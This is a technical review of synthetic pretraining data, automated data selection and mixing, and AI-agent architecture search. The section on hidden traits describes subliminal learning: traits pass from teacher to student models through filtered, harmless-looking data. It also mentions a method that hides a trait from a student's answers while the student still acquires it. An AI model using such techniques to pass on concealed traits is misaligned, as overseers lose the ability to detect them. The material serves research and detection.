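Tests by other groups had more mixed results. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters at Meta for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025). Rewritten text alone was no better than ordinary web text. When the data budget was large, a mixture of one-third rewritten and two-thirds ordinary text reached the same loss as ordinary text alone 5 to 10 times as fast. But the ordinary text was unfiltered, so a good filter might have produced some of the same gain. *RePro* (Yu and Xiong, 2025) used a stricter baseline of real text that had passed the DCLM classifier. The Wikipedia-style rewriting from *Rephrasing the Web* did slightly worse than real text alone,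 scoring 28.3 against 28.6 for a 1.4-billion-parameter model and 34.0 against 35.4 for one twice that size.

Yu and Xiong got better results by training the rewriter with reinforcement learning. They rewarded a 1-billion-parameter model for raising a page's quality score while keeping its meaning, structure and approximate length. This raised the two scores to 29.7 and 36.7. Rewriting still improves on well-filtered text, but by much less than the largest multipliers suggest, and a poor prompt can make the data worse.

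Researchers also disagree about the best share of synthetic text. Kang and colleagues found that about 30% was best for rewritten pages. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues got their best results with 60–80% in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026). One likely reason is that Kang's team measured loss on varied text, while Niklaus and Yamaguchi's team used benchmark scores. Turning pages into tables followed by a question raised scores on a reading test by 18.7 points but lowered them on two tests of common sense. A developer who wants high scores on question-answering tests will therefore choose more synthetic text than one who wants a model that predicts ordinary writing well. The two teams also used different prompts and source pages.

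### Why does rewriting help?

One possible reason is that rewritten text is denser. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), Wikipedia-style rewrites averaged 708 tokens, compared with 1,243 for documents in DCLM, the collection they were rewritten from. If a rewrite keeps the useful content, a model learns more from each token. DatologyAI tested this by asking a model to summarise pages. A small model trained on pages and their summaries averaged 46.7% on 14 tests, compared with 45.5% for one that saw the same pages twice. The summaries nearly matched Cosmopedia (47.1%), a collection of textbook-style articles and stories that a larger model wrote from topic prompts.

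Rewriting can also bring the text closer to how people will use the model. People mostly use language models through chat, but less than 3% of the web text that DatologyAI sampled was conversational. Adding more natural conversations improved test scores only slightly, and the benefit soon levelled off. Question formats raised scores on reading tests much more, which suggests that resembling the test matters more than resembling conversation in general.

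The third explanation is that new wording does less harm than repetition. In another DatologyAI experiment, 20 billion distinct tokens gave a score of 46.2%, and 10 billion tokens used twice gave 45.5%. Replacing the second pass with model-written continuations of the text brought the score back to 46.2%. Yu and Xiong tested a choice developers often face when good pages run short. Repeating 7.2 billion tokens of well-filtered text about four times gave their 1.4-billion-parameter model a score of 28.6. Loosening the filter to double the amount of real text lowered the score to 27.1, but doubling the well-filtered text with their rewrites raised the score to 29.7.

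None of these effects alone explains the 50.4% that DatologyAI reached with its full method in the same small setting. They also overlap, since a summary is denser and avoids repetition. Variety seems to matter too. Niklaus and colleagues asked several models of similar size to turn pages into mathematics problems. Qwen 3 followed the instructions almost perfectly, but 7,619 of its 10,000 outputs began with the same heading. SmolLM2 gave complete solutions only 68% of the time in a smaller sample, yet models trained on its more varied text performed better.

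### Does a rewrite contain anything new?

A rewrite can contain only what was in the source page or the writer model, plus any errors the writer makes. The benefit probably doesn't come mainly from the writer's knowledge, because larger writers mostly don't produce better training text. In experiments by Niklaus and colleagues, later models with 1.2 billion parameters scored 15.3 when trained with text from a 1-billion-parameter writer and 14.8 with text from a 27-billion-parameter writer of the same family. Later models with 6.2 billion parameters did about equally well with either writer. Kang and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter writer was better than one with 3 billion, but that one with 70 billion brought no further gain.

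This suggests that much of the benefit comes from the new form, but it doesn't rule out that the rewriting model also passes on knowledge. DatologyAI acknowledges that the model writing continuations had been trained on far more than the 20 billion tokens in the experiment, and may have added facts from that training. The successors in these tests were also mostly small models trained on little text, so they had plenty to learn from an existing model. The experiments provide little evidence about whether rewriting helps a successor much stronger than the model doing the rewriting, which is what a frontier developer needs to know.

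Rewriting can also lose information. When Yu and Xiong checked 30,000 pages, their trained rewriter preserved about 95% of the key points and omitted up to 92% fewer key points than rewriters that only followed a prompt. Developers need an outside check if they want text beyond what the model writing it can reliably produce. For mathematics and code, a program can often test an answer, and keeping only the correct answers gives the later model better examples than the first model produces on average. Developers use the same principle when they write tasks for reinforcement learning.

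### Can models degrade by learning from models?

Model collapse is a loss of quality that can occur when each model learns from the output of the one before. Shumailov and colleagues formalised the idea in 2023. Rare content disappears first. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 10,000 documents, and a model that has learned this frequency exactly writes 10,000 new documents for its successor. The chance that none of them contains the fact is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. If none does and the successor learns only from these documents, it never sees the fact, and later generations can't recover it from one another's text. If the developer keeps the original documents and adds the synthetic ones, the fact stays in the training data, though it may make up a smaller share.

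The harm from training on synthetic text depends on the kind of text. Kang and colleagues cite an experiment in which even 1% synthetic data caused collapse in a small model trained on simple stories. In their own, much larger experiments, they found no such damage from rewritten pages, but textbook-style articles that a model wrote from keywords did raise the loss, especially when there was little training data. A rewriter works from a different human-written page each time, which helps preserve variety. Niklaus and colleagues also found that later models did better when half their training text was synthetic than when all of it was, for all four formats they tried.

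Both teams studied a single round, in which one model writes text for one successor. Su and colleagues at Nvidia hope for a "flywheel", in which better data produces better models, which then improve the data. Small losses of variety could add up over many rounds, and evidence from a single round can't rule that out.

### Hidden traits in harmless data

A successor can also pick up habits that nobody can see in the text it is trained on. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) uses the standard procedure. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to produce sequences of numbers. They remove any visible reference to cats and fine-tune a copy of the original model, the "student", on 10,000 of the remaining examples. Then they ask the student 50 questions,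 such as what its favourite animal is, and count how often it chooses cats. The student can acquire the teacher's preference even though it was fine-tuned only on numbers.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that subliminal learning is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model. That makes it a more obvious concern for fine-tuning, where a developer may train a model on text from a closely related one, than for pretraining a new model from scratch. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original parameters unchanged. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't tell whether LoRA was responsible.

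Students don't always copy the trait exactly. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested preferences for 30 colours and found that a student often became more likely to name the teacher's colour or a related one. Filtering by meaning won't remove such signals, since the numbers look harmless. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes methods for looking for these signals in a model's internal activity. It also describes a method that combines several datasets to keep a trait from showing in the student's answers, but doesn't stop the student from learning it.

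Using a model only to filter data may carry a similar risk. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* describes a variant in which the biased teacher only scores existing examples, and researchers train the student on those that best agree with it. Human-written text may therefore still carry a model's influence if a model selected it.

### How much compute does data preparation use?

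Filtering takes little compute per token, while the compute needed for writing depends heavily on the size of the model that does it. The table's filtering figures come from Penedo and colleagues, and its writing figures come from Niklaus and colleagues and include their own collection, FinePhrase.

| Job | Model | Tokens | H100 chip-hours | Tokens per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering FineWeb | Small classifier | 15 trillion | 6,000 | 2.5 billion |
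| Writing FinePhrase | SmolLM2, 1.7 billion parameters | 486 billion | About 14,700 | 33 million |
| Writing Cosmopedia | Mixtral 8x7B | 25 billion | Over 10,000 | Under 2.5 million |
| Writing ReWire | Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 400 billion | About 352,000 | 1.1 million |

The training times in *DataComp-LM* imply that one H100 trains a 7-billion-parameter model on about 37 million tokens an hour. Writing a token with SmolLM2 therefore takes about as much chip time as training such a model on it once, while writing it with the 70-billion-parameter model takes over 30 times as much. Rewriting adds proportionally less chip time when the later model is larger. For a later model with 70 billion active parameters, rewriting with SmolLM2 would add only about a tenth to the chip time needed to train on the text once. The total can still be large, as when Arcee AI used over a million chip-hours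 to write synthetic data for Trinity.

Developers also have to find out which filters and prompts work. Penedo and colleagues used about 80,000 chip-hours to train more than 70 test models, over 13 times the chip-hours it took to run the FineWeb-Edu classifier on the whole collection.

*Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* gives a rule for how much compute a developer can use on data without increasing the total. Data with a multiplier of m cuts the training compute from C to C/m. That leaves up to C − C/m for work on the data, which is a share of 1 − 1/m of the original compute. The share is up to 50% for a multiplier of 2 and up to 83% for a multiplier of 6. The article recommends 80%, based on published multipliers of 6 to 9.

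Those multipliers are probably too high for a developer who already filters well. The FineWeb-Edu figure comes from comparing it with another web collection on MMLU alone, and the *BeyondWeb* figure from comparing it with lightly cleaned text. If better data brings a multiplier of only 1.2 over a good existing collection, the same rule allows 17%. A developer who trains several successors on the same collection can spend more, because the work is done only once and benefits each of them.

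## Can AI agents devise rules for selecting and mixing data?

Agents can already write working rules for choosing training data, but the gains so far have been tiny when the starting collection is good. Before trying agents, researchers had automated much of this work by training many small models on different mixtures of data and using statistics to predict the best mixture for a large one. An agent can write any program that picks documents, which gives it far more options but also more chances to settle on a rule that did well only by luck.

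### Finding a mixture by regression

A developer wants the data mixture that gives the trained model the lowest loss on chosen text, but testing each mixture means training another model. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) survey ways around this problem in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*. They note that two simple rules are still strong baselines: giving all sources equal shares, or giving each source a share in proportion to its size.

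Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RegMix*, treated the search as a regression problem:

1. They drew 512 random mixtures of 17 sources from the Pile and trained a tiny model on each, with 1 million parameters and 1 billion tokens.
2. They measured each model's loss on a target text, in this case web pages.
3. They fitted a predictor that estimates the loss from the shares.
4. They used it to score a large number of untried mixtures, at a rate of a million in under ten seconds, and averaged the best 100.
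5. They trained a model with 1 billion parameters on the result.

An invented example with three sources shows how this can find a mixture that nobody has tried. Suppose the sources are web pages, code and books, and the target text is a programming forum. Tiny models trained on a single source have losses of 3.00 (web), 3.20 (code) and 3.60 (books). Half web and half books gives 3.30, and half code and half books gives 3.40, both exactly midway between the single-source losses. But half web and half code gives 2.85, which is 0.25 below the midpoint, so these two sources help each other. With w, c and b as the three shares, this formula fits all six results:

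L = 3.0w + 3.2c + 3.6b − wc.

Its lowest value is 2.84, at 60% web, 40% code and no books. Without the last term, the formula would recommend web pages alone.

Liu and colleagues used decision trees, which can also capture such interactions. For 64 models with 1 billion parameters each, the predicted ranking of mixtures had a correlation of 0.97 with the true ranking, compared with 0.88 for a linear formula. The method relies on mixtures ranking in the same order for small and large models, which they mostly did here.

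Training all 512 tiny models took about 2% of the compute needed to train one of the larger ones. Models trained on the chosen mixture averaged 47.3 across the team's tests, compared with 45.1 for the mixture that the Pile's makers had picked by hand. But models trained only on the Pile's web pages averaged 46.8. Most of the gain came from using more web text, which a person could have tried without any search.

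### Other ways to search

*DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) used only two small models to choose a mixture, each with 280 million parameters. The first was trained on a starting mixture, as a reference. While the second, the proxy, trained, an algorithm kept raising the shares of the sources on which the proxy was furthest behind the reference. The average shares over that run became the mixture for a model with 8 billion parameters. This model needed 2.6 times fewer steps to match the accuracy of the baseline, which was again trained on the Pile's hand-picked mixture. The search took 8% of the compute of the full run, so the net compute multiplier was about 2.2. The algorithm raised the share of the Pile's main web collection from 11% to 61%. With a 1-billion-parameter proxy, it favoured a different web collection, so the result depends partly on the proxy.

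Data mixing laws replace the decision trees with an explicit formula. For each validation text i, Chen and colleagues give it as

Lᵢ = cᵢ + aᵢ × exp(tᵢ₁k₁ + tᵢ₂k₂ + … + tᵢₙkₙ),

where k₁ to kₙ are the shares, cᵢ is a floor, aᵢ sets how much the mixture matters, and tᵢⱼ is negative if more of source j lowers the loss on text i. For any single text, the formula's best mixture is always one source alone. A true mixture appears only when the developer balances the losses on several texts. Chen and colleagues also warn that the best shares change with scale. Code and mathematics speed up learning when there are few training tokens, but their benefit fades as the budget grows, and varied web text may then matter more.

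Web text does not come divided into sources, so Diao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-CLIMB*, sorted pages by meaning into about 20 groups. Many random mixtures are poor and waste proxy runs, so they used random mixtures for only the first 64 proxies. They then trained 32 more on mixtures that looked promising, and finally 16 more, refitting the predictor each time. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on the resulting mixture averaged 60.4%, compared with 59.4% for the RegMix method and 57.9% for a random mixture. Doubling the number of proxy runs raised the score from 60.4% to 61.1%, while shrinking the proxies from 350 million to 62 million parameters lowered it only from 60.4% to 60.1%. Finer groups require more proxy runs, and *Olmix* (2026) found that the number needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of groups.

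Model merging lets researchers compare data mixtures without training a model on each one. In *Decouple Searching from Training*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained seven copies of one base model, each on a different dataset mixed half and half with general text. To imitate a model trained on 70% of one dataset and 30% of another, they averaged the two copies' parameters with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Testing another mixture then takes only a new average and a benchmark run of about 0.3 chip-hours. The method relies on training having changed the parameters only slightly, by about 10% on the team's measure.

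To check the merged models, the team trained 96 real ones on 50 billion tokens each. The merged proxies, which took about 210 billion training tokens in total, ranked the mixtures about as well as 112 ordinary proxies, which took 1,344 billion. The correlations were 0.81 and 0.82. Among the best quarter of the mixtures, they dropped to 0.59 and 0.57, so both kinds of proxy are better at ruling out bad mixtures than at finding the best one.

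Developers also use automated mixing for models they release. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a search over variations on a hand-made mixture. The search brought large gains in coding and mathematics but slightly lower scores on several common-sense tests. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) describes a method that uses word statistics to estimate which texts will help. This estimate takes about 2,000 hours on ordinary processors. The method then trains a small model on 50 billion tokens of each proposed mixture and repeats the process until scores stop improving.

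### Learning the value of each document

A mixture treats all documents from a source alike. In *DataRater*, Calian, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) trained a small model (50 million parameters) to rate documents one by one, with no human definition of quality. The rater gave each document in a batch a weight. A language model took two training steps on the weighted batch, and the team measured its loss on held-out text. They then differentiated through both steps to work out how each of the rater's parameters affected that loss, and adjusted the rater to lower it.

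The simplest case, a single step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η, shows what the rater learns. If document i gets slightly more weight, the held-out loss changes at the rate

−η (∇L · ∇ℓᵢ),

where ∇ℓᵢ and ∇L are the gradients of the loss on the document and on the held-out text. Each gradient lists how its loss responds to every parameter. When the two point in similar directions, learning from the document also improves predictions of the held-out text, so the document's rating goes up.

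The filter helped less when the data was already clean. Discarding 75% of the text worked best for the Pile. For C4, a web collection that its makers had filtered strictly, discarding only 10% worked best, and the filter brought little improvement. At most, the filter saved 46.6% of the compute for training a 1-billion-parameter model. This figure accounts for the compute used to rate documents but not to train the rater, which took 58.4% as much compute as training one such model. Even in the best case, the method therefore saves compute overall only when training at least two models of that size.

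### AutoData

In *AutoData*, Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had agents write the whole selection program. They built on AIDE, a system that treats machine-learning work as a search through a tree of programs, in which each new program refines an earlier one. The documents came from ClimbMix, a collection of 400 billion tokens that Diao and colleagues had produced with their own mixture search. For each document, a program could use:

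- its length and the variety of its wording;
- its topic and format, with 24 categories of each;
- how well a small language model predicts it;
- for part of the collection, counts of factual errors, reasoning steps and invalid reasoning steps, which Gemini 3 Flash supplied.

At each step, the agent wrote a program that picked 14.4 million of the 553 million documents. The team trained a GPT-2-style model with 125 million parameters on a sample of those documents, four times with different random seeds. Each run took about ten minutes on one H100 chip. The agent saw the resulting score and a summary of earlier attempts before it wrote the next program.

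GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro each ran two searches of 200 steps, one to lower the loss on held-out ClimbMix text and one to raise the score on CORE, an average over 22 tests. The six searches produced 1,200 programs and used about 800 chip-hours. By the formula C = 6ND, they took about 20 times as much compute as training the largest model on which the team later tested the results.

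The best rule for lowering the loss came from GPT-5.5. It picks a third of its documents at random. For each of the rest, it draws three candidates and scores them. Varied wording raises the score, and so does text that the small model can predict easily, but the bonus for predictability shrinks when the wording is repetitive, which keeps boilerplate from scoring highly. Unusual length lowers the score. The rule then makes a correction so that no topic or format dominates, adds some random noise, and keeps the best candidate. The best rule for CORE picks half its documents at random, and Gemini's best rule for loss picks 85% at random, so all three are fairly gentle adjustments to random selection.

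The table gives the final results in bits per byte, a form of the loss that doesn't depend on the tokeniser. Lower is better.

| Parameters | Random selection | RegMix | Agent's rule for loss | Agent's rule for CORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.9484 | 0.9550 | 0.9475 | 0.9529 |
| 286 million | 0.8477 | 0.8529 | 0.8473 | 0.8474 |
| 537 million | 0.7806 | 0.7848 | 0.7802 | 0.7791 |
| 897 million | 0.7346 | 0.7401 | 0.7349 | 0.7334 |
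| 1.3 billion | 0.7055 | 0.7124 | 0.7065 | 0.7064 |

At every size up to 897 million parameters, the better of the two agent-written rules beat random selection by a small but statistically significant margin. At 1.3 billion, random selection was slightly ahead. Judging by how fast the loss falls with compute under random selection, the agent's gain at 125 million parameters is equivalent to using about 2% more compute. The largest gain in the table, at 537 million, is equivalent to about 4% more. Both are below the 5% that Reflection treats as noise. By comparison, Meng and colleagues report that replacing FineWeb-Edu with ClimbMix had cut the time to train a GPT-2-level model by about 27%. That earlier work, done without an agent, brought a much larger gain than the agents' search within ClimbMix.

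### How such a search can mislead

Meng and colleagues emphasise that the agents beat three human-designed methods: RegMix, a perplexity filter (which selects documents by how hard they are to predict) and the DCLM classifier. Random selection also had a lower loss than all three at every size, so they were easy to beat. These methods were at a disadvantage because ClimbMix had already gone through classifiers and a mixture search. The held-out text also came from ClimbMix, so any method that shifted the balance of topics made the training data less like the held-out text.

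The choice of proxy matters too. The rule for CORE had a clearly higher loss than random selection at 125 million parameters, but the lowest loss of all the methods at 537 and 897 million. A developer who chose by loss on the small proxy would have rejected the rule that worked best in those two larger models.

Picking the best of many noisy results also exaggerates the gain. If 200 rules were all exactly as good as random selection, the best would still look about 2.7 standard deviations better than average by chance. The winning rule for loss was 5.6 standard deviations ahead in the search, too much for luck alone, and it kept a small lead in the final runs at the same size. The winning rule for CORE was 7.3 standard deviations ahead in the search. In the final comparison at 125 million parameters, it averaged 0.114, against 0.104 for random selection, but the random-selection runs had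 a standard deviation of 0.0125. No gain on CORE was statistically significant at any size.

Training four proxies per rule reduces training noise, but all four used the same sample of documents, so a lucky sample could still raise a rule's score. Luck could also explain the team's finding that the counts from Gemini 3 Flash were the most useful features. With different sets of features, GPT-5.5's best rules beat random selection by only 1.7 to 2.1 standard deviations, and the best of about 30 useless rules would beat it by 2 standard deviations by chance alone.

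### Agents that don't train a proxy

*Data Darwinism Part II* (Mi, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes DataEvolve, a system that writes instructions for cleaning pages instead of choosing among them, and uses no proxy models. One model lists the problems in 100 sample pages, a second writes cleaning instructions, a third applies them to 500 pages, and a fourth compares 50 cleaned pages with the originals and grades the cleaning from 1 to 10. The instructions with the highest grade become the starting point for the next round. After 30 rounds for each of eight categories of academic web text, the instructions called for removing menus, advertisements and duplicate sentences while protecting equations, code and drug names.

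The team trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. The average score over 18 tests was 40.2 with the raw text, 41.2 with text cleaned under lower-graded instructions, and 44.1 with the best instructions. This gain is much larger than AutoData's, and the higher-graded instructions did produce better results in the one comparison the team made. But almost 90% of the improvement came from four multiple-choice tests on which the model trained on raw text scored close to chance. The average gain on the other 14 was only about 0.6 points. Cleaner text may have helped the model learn to handle multiple-choice questions sooner, as well as teaching it more facts.

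The comparison also excludes the compute used for cleaning. The team used gpt-oss-120b, which has about 5 billion active parameters, to process 672 billion tokens into 504 billion. At 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token read or written, that takes about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, a third more than was used to train the 3-billion-parameter model.

Mi and colleagues chose grades over proxy models partly because differences between cleaning strategies often appear only after hundreds of billions of training tokens, and the ranking can reverse during training. If that holds generally, AutoData's ten-minute runs could easily make the wrong rule look best. But a page that a model grades highly isn't always good training data, as the filter comparison in *DataComp-LM* showed.

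Other systems give the agent more direct feedback or a narrower choice. In *CurateEvo* (2026), an agent rewrites the code that prepares post-training data. It studies the tasks that the trained model failed, changes the code to cover them, then trims the data to save compute. The system undoes any revision that doesn't improve the balance between performance and compute use. *AutoLLMResearch* (2026) includes a task in which the agent sees the best mixtures for a 3-billion-parameter model and must pick one from a fixed list for a 7-billion-parameter model. A fixed list reduces the chance of picking a mixture that scored well by luck, but it also prevents the agent from finding a new one.

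## Can AI find better model architectures?

In small models, AI agents can find architectures that outperform the ones they start from. Gains in larger models have been modest, and researchers have rarely tested the agents' designs beyond a few billion parameters. People tried to automate architecture design long before language models could write code. Trying hundreds of designs is now fairly easy, but showing that one is better can take more compute than the whole search.

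### The three parts of a search

An architecture search needs a space of allowed designs, a method for choosing which to try, and a way to score each one. If a network has 12 layers and each layer can use one of four operations, the space contains 4¹², or about 17 million, designs. Nobody can train them all, so the method has to learn from a few hundred or a few thousand results. The score usually comes from a proxy model, a shorter training run, or both.

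Modern architecture search began at Google with *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016), which used a small network, called the controller, to design other networks one choice at a time. Zoph and Le trained each design and used its accuracy on held-out data as the reward, so the controller became more likely to repeat choices that had worked. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, the best design had an error rate of 3.65%, 0.09 percentage points lower than the previous best network of a similar kind.

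The search ran on 800 GPUs, but surveys report different durations. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) gives two weeks, *Neural Architecture Search* (2018) three to four weeks, and *AutoML* (2019) 28 days. These durations amount to between about 270,000 and 540,000 GPU-hours.

Most of this compute went into training every candidate from scratch. In 2018, Pham and colleagues avoided that with ENAS, which uses weight sharing. It treats each candidate as part of one large network, so candidates that use the same operation share its trained parameters. According to *AutoML*, an ENAS search took about 10 hours on one GPU.

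DARTS, published the same year, replaced the choice between operations with a blend of all of them. If a layer could use any of the operations o₁ to oₙ, its output for an input x was

p₁o₁(x) + p₂o₂(x) + … + pₙoₙ(x), where pᵢ = e^(αᵢ) / (e^(α₁) + … + e^(αₙ)).

The numbers α₁ to αₙ were adjustable, like the network's other parameters, so ordinary training could raise the share of the operations that lowered the loss. At the end, the researchers kept the operations with the largest shares. The search took only a few GPU-days, but an operation that works well in a blend may not work as well when the final network uses it alone.

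Google researchers also applied evolutionary search to language in "The Evolved Transformer" (2019). They started from the Transformer, made random changes to the better designs, and trained the ones that did well early on for longer. The resulting model translated as well as the original large Transformer with 37.6% fewer parameters. Strubell and colleagues estimated that the search took about 33,000 hours on one of Google's TPU chips, but their estimate was far too high because they assumed the search used full-size models when it used smaller ones.

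Primer (2021) came from a similar search over low-level programs. At 1.9 billion parameters, it needed about a third as much compute as a standard Transformer to reach the same performance. Most of the gain came from squaring the output of the activation function and adding a small operation that mixes neighbouring tokens.

### Was the search method responsible?

In 2019, Li and Talwalkar picked architectures at random from the same search spaces that other teams had explored with more elaborate methods. Random search with weight sharing found a language model at least as good as the one found by DARTS, one of those methods, and an image model that was nearly as good. The people who built the search spaces had already excluded most of the bad designs, so they deserved much of the credit for the results.

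In 2021, Narang and colleagues at Google tested whether published improvements to the Transformer worked outside their original test settings. They rebuilt dozens of them in one codebase and found that most brought no meaningful improvement. Most of the exceptions were minor changes or had been developed in that same codebase. A design can end up suited to the data, settings and software used to develop it, and an automated search is especially prone to this because it tests every candidate in one setting.

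### Designs written as code

A language model can write the program for a new network, so nobody has to list the permitted parts in advance. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) describes the resulting space of designs as essentially unbounded, but in practice models search a narrower range. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (2026) argues that language models struggle to write complex designs that run, and that they favour a narrow set of patterns from their training data.

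Both papers therefore divide the work between a language model and conventional algorithms. In *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent*, software cuts existing code into reusable modules, an algorithm that favours variety picks the broad change, and the language model fills in the details. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, the language model proposes whole designs, which the system tests in short training runs. The system then splits a design into slots with several options each, and a conventional method searches the combinations. The language model's proposals thus shape the set of designs to be searched, and Li and Talwalkar's evidence suggests that the choice of this set mattered most in the older searches.

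*Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that write code with a conventional tuning program limited to a fixed list of settings. One task was to shrink a language model with 50.3 million parameters while keeping its quality above a threshold. Each search could run up to 100 experiments of about ten minutes on one GPU. The tuning program got the model down to 26.4 million parameters. Claude Opus 5 reached 15.2 million by making one change at a time, and the best of the more elaborate agent systems reached 13.2 million. Some agents saved parameters by passing the text through the same block several times, with a separate adjustable strength for each pass. This design closely resembles recent published work.

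The team later let an agent combine discoveries from all nine of its tasks and trained the result for an hour. Its training loss was 2.544, compared with 2.617 for the starting program at equal compute. The discoveries included optimiser changes, so architecture alone doesn't account for the gain.

### ASI-Arch

The best-known architecture search by language models is ASI-Arch, which looked for better forms of linear attention. Liu, Nan and colleagues (2025) presented it in *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* as the first "artificial superintelligence for AI research".

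In standard attention, the model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so twice as much text takes about four times as much work. Linear attention stores what it has read in a table of numbers, S, whose size never changes. DeltaNet, the design ASI-Arch started from, updates the table like this:

S ← S + β(v − Sk)kᵀ.

Here k is a key, which acts as an address, and v is the value to store there. Sk is what the table currently returns for that key, so v − Sk is the error, and β sets how much of it to correct. If β is 1 and the key has length 1, looking up k after the update gives Sk + (v − Sk), which is v. The update also slightly changes what the table returns for other keys that overlap with k, so much of the research in this field is about storing new values without damaging old ones. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next model combines ordinary attention with Gated DeltaNet, a later version of this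 layer.

ASI-Arch ran the following loop:

1. A "researcher" agent took a design at random from the ten best so far, read summaries of four others ranked 11th to 50th, and wrote the code for a modified version. It could also draw on lessons extracted from nearly 100 papers.
2. Automatic checks rejected designs that were too similar to earlier ones or that let the model see the tokens it was supposed to predict.
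3. An "engineer" agent trained the design. If the program crashed, the agent read the error log and repaired the code. The system stopped designs that trained far more slowly than the others.
4. A language model graded the design for qualities such as novelty and complexity.
5. An "analyst" agent compared the result with closely related designs and wrote notes for later rounds.

Each design's score was the average of three numbers between 0 and 1: one for its loss relative to DeltaNet's, one for its benchmark results, and the language model's grade. The team added the grade because a search that relies on test results alone can raise them without producing a better design.

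The system tried 1,773 designs with about 20 million parameters, each trained on a billion tokens, which took about 10,000 GPU-hours. Of these, 1,350 beat DeltaNet on both loss and benchmarks. The team removed designs that were too large or complex, then trained about 400 of the rest at 340 million parameters, again on a billion tokens, which took another 10,000 GPU-hours. The team called 106 of them state of the art. Finally, it trained five on 15 billion tokens. The best of these, PathGateFusionNet, divides its processing among copying the current token, using nearby text, using text further back, and using DeltaNet's memory.

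### How strong is the ASI-Arch result?

All five finalists beat the three baselines on the team's tests. They averaged between 48.2 and 48.5, compared with 46.5 for DeltaNet, 47.3 for Gated DeltaNet, and 47.8 for Mamba2, an efficient design from 2024. Their lead over Mamba2 was at most 0.7 points. The comparison didn't include an ordinary Transformer. The formula C = 6ND puts each final run at about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of what Reflection used to pretrain Beam.

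The earlier filters were weak. More than three-quarters of all the designs passed the first one, so beating DeltaNet at that size was not hard. The team also used only 500 questions from each benchmark at this stage. For a score around 37% on seven benchmarks, the sampling error is about 0.8 points, although using the same questions for every design would cancel some of it. At least one published design, SpectralContextMixer, should have failed the filter because its loss at 20 million parameters was 5.15, worse than DeltaNet's 4.57, and its benchmark score was slightly lower too.

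Results for small models were also a poor guide to results for larger ones. HyenaMAFR's lead over Gated DeltaNet shrank from 4.1 points at 20 million parameters to 1.3 at 340 million, while OutputAwareMultiScaleRouter's lead grew from 0.4 points to 2.5.

Liu, Nan and colleagues also claim to have found the first "scaling law for scientific discovery", because the number of state-of-the-art designs rose in a straight line with the GPU-hours spent. A search that learns nothing would also produce a straight line. If each new design has the same chance of beating a fixed baseline, testing twice as many designs will produce about twice as many that beat it. To establish a law of discovery, they would need to show how much the best design improves as compute grows, which a count of winning designs doesn't measure.

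*ASI-Evolve* (2026) reports 1,773 rounds of search and 105 designs that beat DeltaNet. These numbers are so close to the original ones that the paper is probably describing the same search rather than independently confirming its results.

### A team of agents with different specialities

In October 2026, *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) reported a stronger search for linear attention designs. It used 16 agents, all running GPT-6 Astra. Each agent had a briefing from a different field, such as signal filtering or dynamical systems, kept private notes, and read a shared record of results. A scheduler gave more turns to agents whose recent designs had improved on the team's best, but also gave turns to agents that had made few attempts. Two reviewer agents examined each proposal before any training.

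The agents tried to improve Gated DeltaNet-2 (GDN2). Earlier designs used a single number to control both how much old content to erase and how much new content to write. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026) gave the two operations separate controls.

The search lasted 80 rounds and trained 63 designs with 150 million parameters each. The winner, Context-First DeltaNet (CFDN), adds a vector alongside GDN2's table. The vector contributes the same information to every lookup, while the table's contribution depends on the key. When their joint prediction is wrong, the vector learns from the error first and the table corrects what remains. An earlier version updated the table first, which improved text prediction but weakened retrieval and common sense. Another agent noticed the trade-off and reversed the order.

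All the models in the comparison used the same training compute, so designs that need more computation per token were trained on less text. The team then trained a version of CFDN with 1.3 billion parameters. In the table, perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

| Test | GDN2, 150 million | CFDN, 150 million | GDN2, 1.3 billion | CFDN, 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
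| Perplexity on WikiText | 34.93 | 33.84 | 16.05 | 15.74 |
| Perplexity on LAMBADA | 54.74 | 52.33 | 11.22 | 11.04 |
| Common sense (accuracy) | 43.60% | 43.29% | 52.65% | 54.53% |
| Finding planted facts (accuracy) | 25.79% | 29.76% | 66.86% | 67.29% |

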